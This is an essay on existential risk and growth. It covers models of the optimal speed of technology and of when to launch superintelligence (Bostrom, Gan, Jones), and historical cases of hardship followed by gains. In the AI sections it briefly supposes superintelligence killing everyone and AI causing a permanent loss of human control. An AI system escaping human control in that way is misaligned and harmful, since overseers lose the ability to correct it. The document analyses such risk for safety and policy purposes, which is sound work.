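So far the danger has come from having a technology, but speed has a different effect if the danger comes from developing one. Suppose each advance requires an experiment that might destroy the world, and the risk from each experiment is the same however many others are running. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used this assumption in a 2016 model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare to Russian roulette. Doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but stopping lowers it because the later experiments never happen.

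Faster progress increases transition risk when two experiments in one year are more than twice as dangerous as one, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the first. If the yearly state risk is a constant a and the yearly hazard from experimenting is bv², where v is the speed of progress, then each unit of progress adds a/v in state risk and bv in transition risk. The total is smallest at v = √(a/b), so the safest speed is zero only when there is no state risk (a = 0).

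The same reasoning applies to the society in the opening example. If its one-off risk rises smoothly with speed, from 3% at the original pace to 8% at double that pace, the safest pace is about 1.4 times the original. The transition then takes about 72 years, the one-off risk is 4.8%, and the total risk is 11.4%, which is lower than under either earlier option.

The revised version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both increases consumption and reduces total risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the paper's qualification that transition risk can make the safest rate finite, but still concludes that slowing down is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". That doesn't follow, because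 a positive safest rate means only that permanent stagnation isn't the safest option, and the present rate could still be several times too high.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different worry, that rushing may be a mistake if the peak of danger ahead is high enough, as it might be with advanced AI. A high peak alone doesn't defeat the argument for rushing, because if society has to cross it anyway, a higher peak makes each extra year near the top more dangerous. But the worry is justified if society can wait at low risk before the peak and use the time to lower it.

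### Bostrom's surgery

These models treat the survival of civilisation as the only goal. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead considers how long and how well people alive today can expect to live. It examines the launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which might kill everyone or cure ageing and most diseases.

Other writers have compared building such a system to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live some months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. The surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. The analogy is meant to show that not building the system is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die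 within decades unless medicine changes radically.

Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch. At constant mortality, life expectancy is 1/m. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after, and x the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching now gives existing people more quality-adjusted life than never launching if (1 − x)q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, or

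x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If superintelligence gave everyone the mortality of a healthy person in their early twenties, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With no change in the quality of life, launching it is then better if x, the probability that it kills everyone, is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence only extends remaining life to 60 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good, the limit is about 67%.

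The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year lifespan. The calculation also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom allows this reading in a footnote, saying that x can stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. In that version, 3% of people live 1,400 years each and the rest die at once. The average is 42 years, so the transition counts as an improvement.

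### How long to wait

Never launching is an extreme alternative, and a patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall over time. If the initial risk is p₀ and safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). The delay that gives existing people the longest expected life is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

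or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as the yearly fall in launch risk exceeds the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded.

With his mortality figures, the formula gives these delays in years.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
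| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

A short wait removes most of the danger if safety improves very quickly, but if it improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk only a little and people die in the meantime. Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace. The zeros in the left-hand column therefore don't mean that launching is safe. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch as soon as the risk is below about 69%.

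Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so he values each extra year of life less than the one before, which lengthens the waits somewhat. Discounting later years at 3% also lengthens the waits, unless life after the launch is so much better that impatient people want it sooner. A big fall in ordinary mortality, for example from an anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence, would mean fewer people die while waiting and could justify much longer delays.

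The best time to launch also depends on when safety research makes progress. Bostrom expects rapid progress once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. He expects the easiest improvements to run out within a year or so. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests during the pause give information about the danger, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones works better than setting any fixed date.

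He also lists ways a real pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes. Computing hardware might keep improving, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A temporary pause might become permanent, or the enforcement system might grow into an oppressive one. He concludes that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

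### Whose survival counts

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout the paper and leaves the impersonal view for later work. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he took the impersonal view and reached the very different conclusion that even very long delays in technological development can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. As in Ord's comparison of survival with faster progress, a delay of a few decades hardly matters if it makes a very long future even slightly more likely.

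In the waiting problem, the best delay is much longer if the aim is humanity's survival rather than the survival of people alive today. In a simple 2021 model that Bostrom cites, Damon Binder weighs the state risk of waiting against the one-off risk of launching. Humanity's chance of survival is highest if it waits until the proportional yearly gain in its chance of surviving the launch has fallen to the level of the state risk. Suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year, and the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is then about eight months for people alive today and about 29 years for humanity's survival. At Bostrom's mortality rate, half of the people alive today would be dead after 29 years.

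In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the restriction to existing people as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without taking responsibility for it. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for his choice of which analysis to do first. Häggström cares about future generations, and the models give that preference no weight. He also objects that the models measure welfare rather than what people want. He expects that an average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Overriding such preferences for people's own good would be paternalism, and he notes that Bostrom never discusses consent.

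Bostrom has answered similar complaints from other readers. He says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers normally work out what each part of a view implies. He adds that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. On preferences, he points to his discussion of people who care about others. People who want their grandchildren to live have a reason to favour a later launch, while those who want their parents to live have a reason to favour an earlier one, and he thinks the two may roughly cancel out.

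That cancellation works only among people who already exist. Concern for people not yet born favours waiting until the risk is lower. In the example, the best delay rises from eight months to 29 years when only humanity's survival counts, so someone who gives future generations even moderate weight can't take a launch date from Bostrom's tables. His case against an indefinite halt is harder to dismiss, because state risk also gives people who care about the far future a reason not to wait forever.

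### How much danger is growth worth?

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from longer lives. Jones asked a similar question about higher incomes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best stopping time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

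A simplified version shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society switches the AI off after T years, and survivors keep the consumption level they have reached. A year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption, and the planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the yearly welfare of the survivors. As in Ramsey's formula, extra consumption loses value faster when η is higher.

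| η | Best time to run AI | Total extinction risk | Consumption afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% | 55 times today's |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 1.6 times today's |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.4% | 1.3 times today's |

When η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to get more doublings. When η is 2, no amount of consumption could raise welfare by more than a sixth, so the planner soon stops taking risks. Economists commonly use values of η from 1 to 2, and the acceptable risk varies more than tenfold across that range. Jones also finds that the planner tolerates far more risk if AI reduces mortality, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. The same effect produces Bostrom's 97%.

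*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy, compares the gains in health and income from science as a whole with the forecast harm from biological weapons that new science might make possible. The gains are clearly larger if one leaves out the small chance that such weapons end civilisation. Once that chance is included, the result depends on how much the long-run future is worth and on whose forecasts one uses, since the forecasters disagreed widely. Even a small probability can change the result, because all later gains depend on survival.

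Clancy thinks the data are consistent with models in which societies increasingly prioritize safety over growth as they get richer. If AI that transforms society could arrive soon, he also sees value in a few years of differential technological development (advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones). Models in which the only choice is how fast to advance leave out that option.

### When safety research takes time

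Waiting makes a transition safer only if people use the time to reduce the danger. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk falls at a fixed rate while people wait. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, a society can buy safety as soon as it is willing to pay. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead treats safety as knowledge that people have to build up through research.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models one AI company from when AI can fully automate software engineering until AI surpasses top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Using a worked example from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, Gan assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of a permanent loss of human control.

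Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk from the models already in use. Without extra safety research, the transition risk of each advance stays the same. A pause stops the transition risk, but the state risk continues. If the company spends the pause serving customers, it will know no more about safety at the end than it did at the start.

A regulator in Gan's model promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling of about 1%. To prevent a rival from overtaking, it also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve the hazard almost six times. Under Gan's main assumption about how productive safety research is, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its computing power for it. Getting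 below the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research were only half as productive, the minimum would be more than 34 months and the regulator would have to break one of its promises.

Gan proposes putting all computing power into safety research first and starting normal development later. The delay is less of a setback than it seems, because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario. A company that starts a year late can advance at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for both of the policy's promises to hold, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and all of it over the first two.

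Development can sometimes become safer without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while leaving capability research alone, so that every advance arrives on its original date. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, it falls to 51% when customers give up 11.5% of their services during the period and the company does much of the extra safety work early. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. Rules that also slow capability research reduce the chance by at most one more percentage point for the same loss of services. Early safety work helps more because what researchers learn from it protects every later, more powerful model.

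Gan takes the 75% from other people's judgment, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so the results can't show that a particular pause would do more good than harm. But they do change what the earlier models imply about speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity that rises faster or slower, and in their model delay mostly prolongs the danger. When safety knowledge takes time to build, a year's delay can prevent a catastrophe or only add a year of state risk, and a regulator has to decide before knowing how productive the research will be.

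## What followed past disasters and painful reforms?

The harm done by a transition and the likelihood of later gains have so far been assumptions in the models. There is some historical evidence on both, because many societies have become richer or healthier after a period of great hardship. Economists have studied four cases closely: the end of communism in Europe and Central Asia, early industrialisation in Britain, French rule in parts of Germany, and the Black Death. In each case it matters whether life became better than the baseline or only better than at its lowest point, and whether the hardship helped cause the improvement or just came before it.

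### The end of communism

Communist governments fell across eastern Europe from 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Their successors freed prices, sold state-owned firms and opened their economies to foreign trade, some within months and others over many years. Output fell almost everywhere at first. Poland's output passed its 1989 level by about 1996. Russia's official output fell by around 40% and did not return to its 1990 level until the second half of the 2000s. The official figures may exaggerate the Russian fall, because they overstate the value of unwanted Soviet goods and omit part of the new private economy.

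Death records are more reliable. *Autopsy on an Empire* (Brainerd and Cutler, 2005) compares mortality across the formerly communist countries. Russian men's life expectancy at birth fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994, and women's fell by 3.3 years. Men in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Ukraine and Belarus lost between 3.3 and 4.6 years. Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary also had severe economic shocks, but mortality there barely rose. From the mid-1990s, many countries in the region had their fastest gains in life expectancy in recent history.

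In Russia the death rate of men aged 35 to 44 rose by 74% in five years, while that of men aged 75 to 84 rose by 14% and infant mortality fell. By contrast, economic crises often raise mortality most among infants and the elderly. In a household survey covering 1995 to 2001, 1.86% of Russians aged 30 to 55 with only primary education died each year, compared with 0.23% of those with higher education. Life expectancy rose by more than three years after 1994 but fell again after the financial crisis of 1998, and men did not regain their 1989 level until the early 2010s, more than 20 years later. The dip lasted even longer if their life expectancy would otherwise have risen.

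Brainerd and Cutler test six explanations for the rise in mortality. They attribute about a quarter of it to heavier drinking and, more tentatively, another quarter to stress, especially the fear of falling into extreme poverty. Russia's minimum wage dropped from about a third of the average wage to less than 6%, whereas Poland's was still 34% in 2001. About half of the rise remains unexplained. They find little support for several obvious explanations. Failing hospitals don't seem to be the main cause, since deaths in childbirth hardly changed and, in one Siberian city, strokes became more common but no more likely to kill. Nor does hunger, since the share of underweight people stayed the same and poor households did not have significantly more deaths.

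Some of these deaths may have happened even without the transition. An anti-alcohol campaign under Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had raised Russian life expectancy by nearly three years between 1985 and 1987. If that gain was going to fade anyway, counting from 1989 overstates the deaths the transition caused. But the Polish and Czech experience suggests that most of the deaths were not an unavoidable result of freeing prices and selling state firms, though the comparison is imperfect because these countries also differed from Russia in diet, safety nets and closeness to western markets. Brainerd and Cutler estimate that if Russians had changed their consumption of fruit and vegetables as Slovenes did, the mortality gap between working-age men in Russia and eastern Europe would have narrowed by almost half.

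The upheaval had lasting effects on children born during it. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a public lender founded in 1991 to support the transition, surveyed more than 51,000 households with the World Bank. EBRD (2016) reports that people born while governments were freeing prices grew up to be 1.1 cm shorter on average than people from similar social circumstances born earlier or later. Height reflects nutrition and illness in early childhood, and Adsera, Dalla Pozza and colleagues (2019), in *Transition, height and well-being*, interpret the difference as a sign of major deprivation in the first years of reform. A steady trend in height can't explain it, because people born before and after this period are taller. But it is hard to separate the effect of the reforms from that of the economic collapse around them.

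EBRD's *Economic Inclusion Strategy* describes impressive later growth and convergence with the West, but with unequally shared benefits. *EBRD publishes transition report for 2016-2017*, by the Tajik news agency Asia-Plus, quotes a survey report's finding that by 2016 people in the former communist countries were as satisfied with their lives as people on similar incomes in comparable countries elsewhere. The gap in satisfaction closed partly because satisfaction fell in rich countries such as Germany, as Public Finance Focus points out in *Growth reforms must benefit all to keep populists at bay, warns EBRD*.

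Often, the people who suffered most did not share in the later gains. A Russian man who died at 40 in 1994 did not benefit from the growth of the 2000s, and his death did not help produce it. Freer prices and trade may have contributed to both the slump and the recovery, but the excess deaths were a by-product that a better safety net might have reduced.

### Rapid or gradual reform

Economists disagreed at the time about how quickly to reform. Supporters of rapid reform feared that partial measures would not work, because free prices do little good while state monopolies remain. They also feared that officials who profited from the old system would block later steps. Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland instead emphasised uncertainty in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995). They argued that a government can try part of a reform, learn how well it works, and reverse it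 more easily than a full package if the results are bad. People who would reject an irreversible package may therefore accept a first step.

The invented example from earlier shows how valuable the option to turn back can be. Over 200 years, a successful path B gains 1,000 units compared with path A and a failed one loses 2,600, so B needed a success chance above 72%. Suppose people could discover after five years of hardship whether B would succeed, and could return to path A without further loss if it wouldn't. A failed attempt would then lose only 200 units, and B would need a success chance of only about 17%. The advantage shrinks if people learn little in the early years, or if the old system no longer works.

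Reversibility also carries a political risk, because opponents can undo a reform before it has had time to work. Roland and Dewatripont's argument for gradual reform works best when the early steps produce visible benefits and make people want to continue. The EBRD's 2016 report, as quoted by Asia-Plus, found that political and economic reforms were reversed in countries where most people thought the reforms served somebody else's interests. If the people a transition makes worse off can end it, the chance of reaching the better later state depends partly on how well the reformers treat them.

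The countries' later records do not settle the dispute. Poland reformed quickly, Hungary and Slovenia more gradually, and in all three life expectancy rose almost continuously. Ukraine reformed slowly and suffered a long, deep slump. China began gradual reforms in 1978 and grew without a slump, but its economy was mostly rural and its government remained firmly in control. Countries also did not choose their speed at random. A government with capable officials and a good chance of joining the European Union could reform faster, but both advantages would have helped it at any speed.

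Forecasters did poorly at the start of the transition. Poland's reformers planned for a mild recession in 1990 and got a severe one, and Roland later called the size of the general fall in output one of the transition's great surprises. Someone who predicted the slump correctly might still have missed the deaths, because they were concentrated among working-age men rather than the groups most at risk in other crises.

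More than two decades after communism fell, the long-run outcome was still uncertain. The EBRD's *Transition Report 2013* (2013) describes a scenario without further reform in which incomes in Russia, Croatia and Slovenia stop catching up with the West. In another scenario, every country's institutions gradually reach the best level in the European Union. Some countries in central Europe and the Baltics would then reach 80% of the average income of the Union's 15 older members by 2035, about 45 years after communism fell.

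### British wages in early industrialisation

In Britain's industrial revolution, output grew long before most workers saw much benefit. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He names the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in a work published in 1845. In Allen's figures, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, so many workers saw no improvement for most of their adult lives, and the later gains went to their grandchildren. Owners of capital gained much sooner, as their share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth.

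Allen argues that low wages helped to pay for the later improvement. Factories, machines and growing cities needed a great deal of capital. In his model, all saving comes from property owners, so their incomes had to rise before investment could. By about 1850 the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to rise along with productivity.

He tests the explanation by simulating the economy under different conditions. If productivity grows only at its pre-industrial rate, incomes stagnate and inequality does not change. If productivity grows as it actually did but the population stays constant, wages keep up with output almost from the start. But population growth alone can't explain the pause, because the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising.

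If Allen is right, the hardship itself helped to cause the gain. But the model builds in the need for higher profits by assuming that only property owners save. A state that taxed the wealthy and invested the money could in principle have supplied some of the capital without holding wages down, though any British government of the time might not have done so.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes that workers' share of national income fell. He distinguishes what wages could buy from what they cost employers relative to the price of the goods produced. The price of British manufactures such as cotton cloth fell quickly, but workers spent only part of their wages on such goods, so they benefited less from the fall. Measured against the price of output, wages roughly kept up with productivity. On his estimates, workers received 55.8% of national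 income in 1800 and about 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that their share fell to 44% by 1860. Profits still rose, but mostly at the expense of landlords. If so, workers gave up much less to finance investment than Allen supposes.

The size of the wage gap also depends on the source of the figures. Crafts, using newer data than Allen had, estimates that output per worker grew by about 38% from 1780 to 1840. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that wages rose even faster than that. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) uses payments to workers hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year day-labourers worked.

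| Source of the wage estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Figure that Allen quotes | 12% |
| Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Allen and Crafts both reject Clark's wage series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Humphries and Weisdorf's either. But the series differ so much that the choice between them determines whether there was a long pause at all.

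Average wages did not fall even on the lowest estimate, so industrialisation caused a dip only if wages would have risen faster without it. Crafts gives a reason to think they would have fallen instead. Between 1770 and 1820, Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year, more than twice the rate the earlier economy could have sustained without falling wages. Based on past experience, the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25%, but wages rose by nearly 12%. By this estimate, workers in 1820 earned about 50% more than they would have without industrialisation. This assumes the population would have grown as quickly anyway, but new industrial jobs may have encouraged people to marry and have children.

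Wages also don't measure all of the harm. Allen notes that builders put up cities cheaply and that the urban environment suffered. A worker who moved from a village to an industrial town for slightly higher pay could still have been worse off.

### German territories under French rule

French armies conquered much of western Germany after 1792. In many of the places they controlled, they abolished guilds and the remnants of serfdom and introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. They also brought war, plunder and foreign rule. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) examines whether these territories later grew faster than the ones France did not control.

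Their main comparison covers 13 German territories west of the river Elbe. France ruled eight of them for 3 to 19 years. Since no income figures go back far enough, they use the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000 in place of income. In 1800 that share was 11.8% in the occupied territories and 8.5% in the others. By 1900 it was 43.6% and 35.6%, so the gap had grown from about 3 percentage points to 8. After accounting for differences between territories, they estimate that 19 years of French rule added 12 percentage points to the share by 1900.

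That estimate is not statistically significant by itself, and the combined test for 1850, 1875 and 1900 has a p-value of 0.053. When every territory counts equally, whatever its population, the combined p-value rises to 0.46. Acemoglu and colleagues find no benefit by 1850 and accept that the early effect may have been negative. They have no data between 1800 and 1850, so the depth of any early decline is unknown. People who lived through the invasion bore the losses, and any gain went to townspeople two or three generations later.

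Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, object that Acemoglu and colleagues misdate many of the reforms. With corrected dates, the reforms had been in force by 1850 for an average of 32.8 years in the occupied territories, 28.5 years in the unoccupied territories west of the Elbe, and 32.0 years in those to the east. On these figures, most of Germany reformed at about the same time, whether or not the French had occupied it. The correction undermines the claim that earlier reform caused the growth, but it doesn't explain the difference in town populations.

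Kopsidis and Bromley attribute it to coal, which several regions began to mine on a large scale after 1840. Acemoglu and colleagues had already repeated their analysis without the coal-rich Ruhr. The estimated benefit fell only slightly, although the combined result was no longer significant at the 10% level. Kopsidis and Bromley also say that only 5% of Germans lived under French rule for more than six years, and doubt that such brief rule could have mattered. The share calculated from the populations in their own table is about 14%. Their doubt remains reasonable for places such as Hanover, where French rule lasted three years and the old rulers then reversed most of the reforms.

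Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, argues that the areas France occupied already had an economic lead that doesn't show up in town populations. Around 1800, about 25% of people lived in towns in both western and eastern Prussia. But much of the west's industry was in the countryside, and manufacturing employed 9.7% of the west's population, compared with 3.6% of the east's. Edwards uses data on more than 400 Prussian counties and five measures of prosperity, including teachers' pay and tax revenue. He finds no clear benefit from French rule after accounting for location and lasting differences between regions. Eight of his ten estimates of its effect are negative, though most are imprecise.

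Edwards's finding conflicts with one of the checks by Acemoglu and colleagues, whose estimated benefit grows when they allow for how far east a territory lies. His data are more detailed and measure more than town growth, which is a reason to trust them more, but they cover only Prussia. The evidence is compatible with a modest long-run benefit or with none, and it gives little support to the idea that invasion reliably improves institutions.

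Any benefit came from the reforms, not the plunder. Baden adopted a version of the French civil code without being under French rule, so reform didn't require occupation. But French power may still have mattered there, and Prussia began to abolish serfdom only after France defeated it in 1806. The threat of conquest may have persuaded rulers to make changes they had resisted for decades.

### The Black Death

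The Black Death is the clearest of the four cases in which the harm itself produced a gain. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022) review research on it by economists and historians in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*. The plague killed about 40% of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352. How severely it hit a place had little to do with the place's earlier prosperity, so researchers can compare regions and towns that lost different shares of their population.

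At first, survivors of the Black Death were often worse off. Trade broke down, fields went untended and prices rose. But over the following decades, wages and income per person increased in much of western Europe, because fewer workers shared the same land, tools and buildings. The English government tried to hold wages at their old level by law in 1349 and 1351, but employers who needed workers kept paying more.

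Crafts uses an estimate that wages in pre-industrial England fell by about 0.7% for each 1% increase in population. By that estimate, a 40% fall in population would raise wages by roughly a third. But if the survivors' average income also rose by a third, their total income would still be about a fifth lower than the whole population's was before the plague. The plague therefore looks like an improvement only if we consider average income among survivors and leave out the people who died.

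The gains depended on local conditions. In England and the Low Countries (roughly today's Belgium and the Netherlands), people kept much of the increase in income. In Italy, wages fell back as the population recovered. Incomes fell in Spain, which had been thinly populated before the plague, so land was not scarce, and losing people weakened the trade and specialisation on which its prosperity depended. In Egypt, farming relied on irrigation works that needed constant labour, and many decayed.

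The balance of power between landlords and peasants mattered as well as land. When workers are scarce, they can demand better terms, but landlords have more reason to stop them from leaving. Serfdom declined in western Europe after the plague, but landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened it over the following centuries. Historians still disagree about how much the plague caused either change. Still, the same labour shortage could be followed by more freedom or less, depending on whether lords could cooperate and whether peasants had towns to flee to.

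Where higher wages lasted, it was partly because plague kept returning and killing people. England's population took more than two centuries to regain its earlier size. The wage gain would fade as the population grew back, unless something else sustained it. Better institutions, later marriage and more trade may have done so in north-western Europe, but plague was not their only cause.

The size of the workers' gain is also uncertain. Humphries and Weisdorf find that estimates based on day wages overstate medieval incomes and understate incomes during the industrial revolution. A high daily wage doesn't guarantee a high yearly income if people can't find work every day. Their correction makes the improvement in medieval living standards look smaller and the pause in industrial Britain look milder.

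### The path that nobody observed

In all four cases, researchers have to infer the baseline from neighbouring places, earlier trends or models, and small errors in it can make a large difference over several decades. Suppose a country's output drops from 100 to 60, stays there for 10 years and then grows by 5% a year. If output would otherwise have stayed at 100, it takes about 20 years from the drop to catch up with the baseline. If output would have grown by 2% a year, catching up takes nearly 35 years, and if it would have shrunk by 2% a year, catching up takes less than 15.

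Without the transition, the Soviet planned economy might have stagnated, reformed slowly, or collapsed later and more violently. People can defend any of these baselines. A comparison with Poland can show that some countries made the change with fewer deaths, but because Poland also went through the transition, it can't show how either country would have fared under continued communist rule.

The shock also usually affects the comparison group. Prussia's unoccupied provinces reformed partly because of France, so comparing them with occupied areas would understate the effect of French power. Shocks can also spread across borders through migration, trade and fear. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing more distant places to compare, but those places usually differed in more ways before the shock.

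### Missing failures and missing people

People tend to look for worse-then-better stories in societies that are now prosperous. Suppose 100 societies suffer a severe shock, and 30 of them end up above their baseline. If historians write about 27 of those 30 but only 14 of the other 70, two-thirds of the cases they write about will be successes, although the true rate is 30%. Societies that broke up or died out also leave fewer records and fewer descendants to study them. The four cases here have the same weakness, since economists picked them partly because the places later became success stories.

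Franck and Galor (2018), in *Flowers of Evil?*, find the opposite pattern in France, where departments (administrative districts) that adopted steam engines early prospered at first but had lower living standards in the long run. To avoid simply comparing places that were already rich with places that were poor, they use differences in geography and climate that affected the spread of steam engines. Their result is a reason not to treat early hardship as a sign of later success, or early success as a sign that the future is safe.

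Leaving out people who died can distort the evidence even when the country survives. The EBRD's 2016 life satisfaction survey could include only people who were still alive, so its finding that satisfaction had caught up leaves out the men who died in the 1990s. Brainerd and Cutler's household survey could record a death only if another household member was left to report it. It therefore missed the deaths of people who lived alone, and its death rates were 10% to 20% below the national ones.

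The historical record cannot include human extinction, however high the past risk was, because nobody would have been left to write it. Humanity's long survival is therefore weaker evidence of resilience than it appears, at least for dangers that would have left no survivors.

### Recovery with help from outside

None of these shocks affected the whole world equally. Poland could sell to western Europe, copy its laws, borrow its money, and eventually join the European Union. The German territories adopted machines that British inventors had developed. The Black Death reached Asia, Europe and North Africa but not the Americas, and in Europe it left most tools, buildings and knowledge intact. That allowed wages to rise after the plague, since each survivor had more land and equipment.

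A disaster that destroyed farmland, factories or the knowledge needed to run them would not leave more of them for each survivor. If it struck every country at once, survivors would also have no undamaged economy from which to import food, skills or institutions. Past recoveries that relied on healthy neighbours or intact capital are therefore little evidence of the chances of recovering from a global catastrophe.

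## Would the world after a global catastrophe be better or worse?

A global catastrophe might leave no healthy neighbours to help with recovery, so judging its long-run effects means reasoning mostly from causes instead of precedents. In an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Nick Beckstead compares disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people with those that would kill everyone. People who care most about the very long-term future have often focused on extinction, assuming humanity would recover from anything less and carry on much as before. Beckstead also thinks full recovery is more likely than not, but because the lesser disasters are much more probable than extinction, he isn't confident enough in recovery to neglect them.

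Brian Tomasik's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) quotes the median estimates from a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks.

| Disaster | Over 1 million dead | Over 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

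These are opinions and could be badly wrong. If they are roughly right, about nine in ten of the nuclear wars that killed a billion people would leave survivors. If humanity failed to recover from one in nine of those, the wars with survivors would threaten its long-run future as much as the wars that killed everyone.

### Could progress start again?

Scholars disagree about why science and living standards have advanced so quickly over the past few centuries. Beckstead asked several historians and economists whether this progress was inevitable. The historian David Christian thought that any species able to pass on large amounts of knowledge would almost inevitably learn to use fossil fuels. He pointed out that four regions with little contact (Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific) developed along similar lines at different speeds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued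 instead that industrialisation required an unusual scientific culture, which encouraged Europeans to experiment, question authority and put discoveries to use. He thought that without this culture, no other country would ever have developed antibiotics or computers. If Mokyr is right, survivors of a catastrophe would have to preserve that culture or be lucky enough to invent it again.

Past disasters can't settle the disagreement. The Black Death came before rapid progress began, and by Beckstead's figures neither world war nor the 1918 influenza killed more than about 5% of the world's population. He compares humanity to someone looking after a sapling without knowing how saplings work. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches and survived, that person still couldn't be confident that it would grow into a great redwood.

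Scientists learn many of their skills by working with experts, and much of what they learn is never written down. A catastrophe that hit the main centres of research hardest could therefore stop progress for decades, even if libraries survived. Beckstead worries that during such a stall, people could still use and copy existing weapons but would make little progress on protection, so state risk would keep building up. He also worries that an authoritarian government might take control and use existing technology to make its power permanent.

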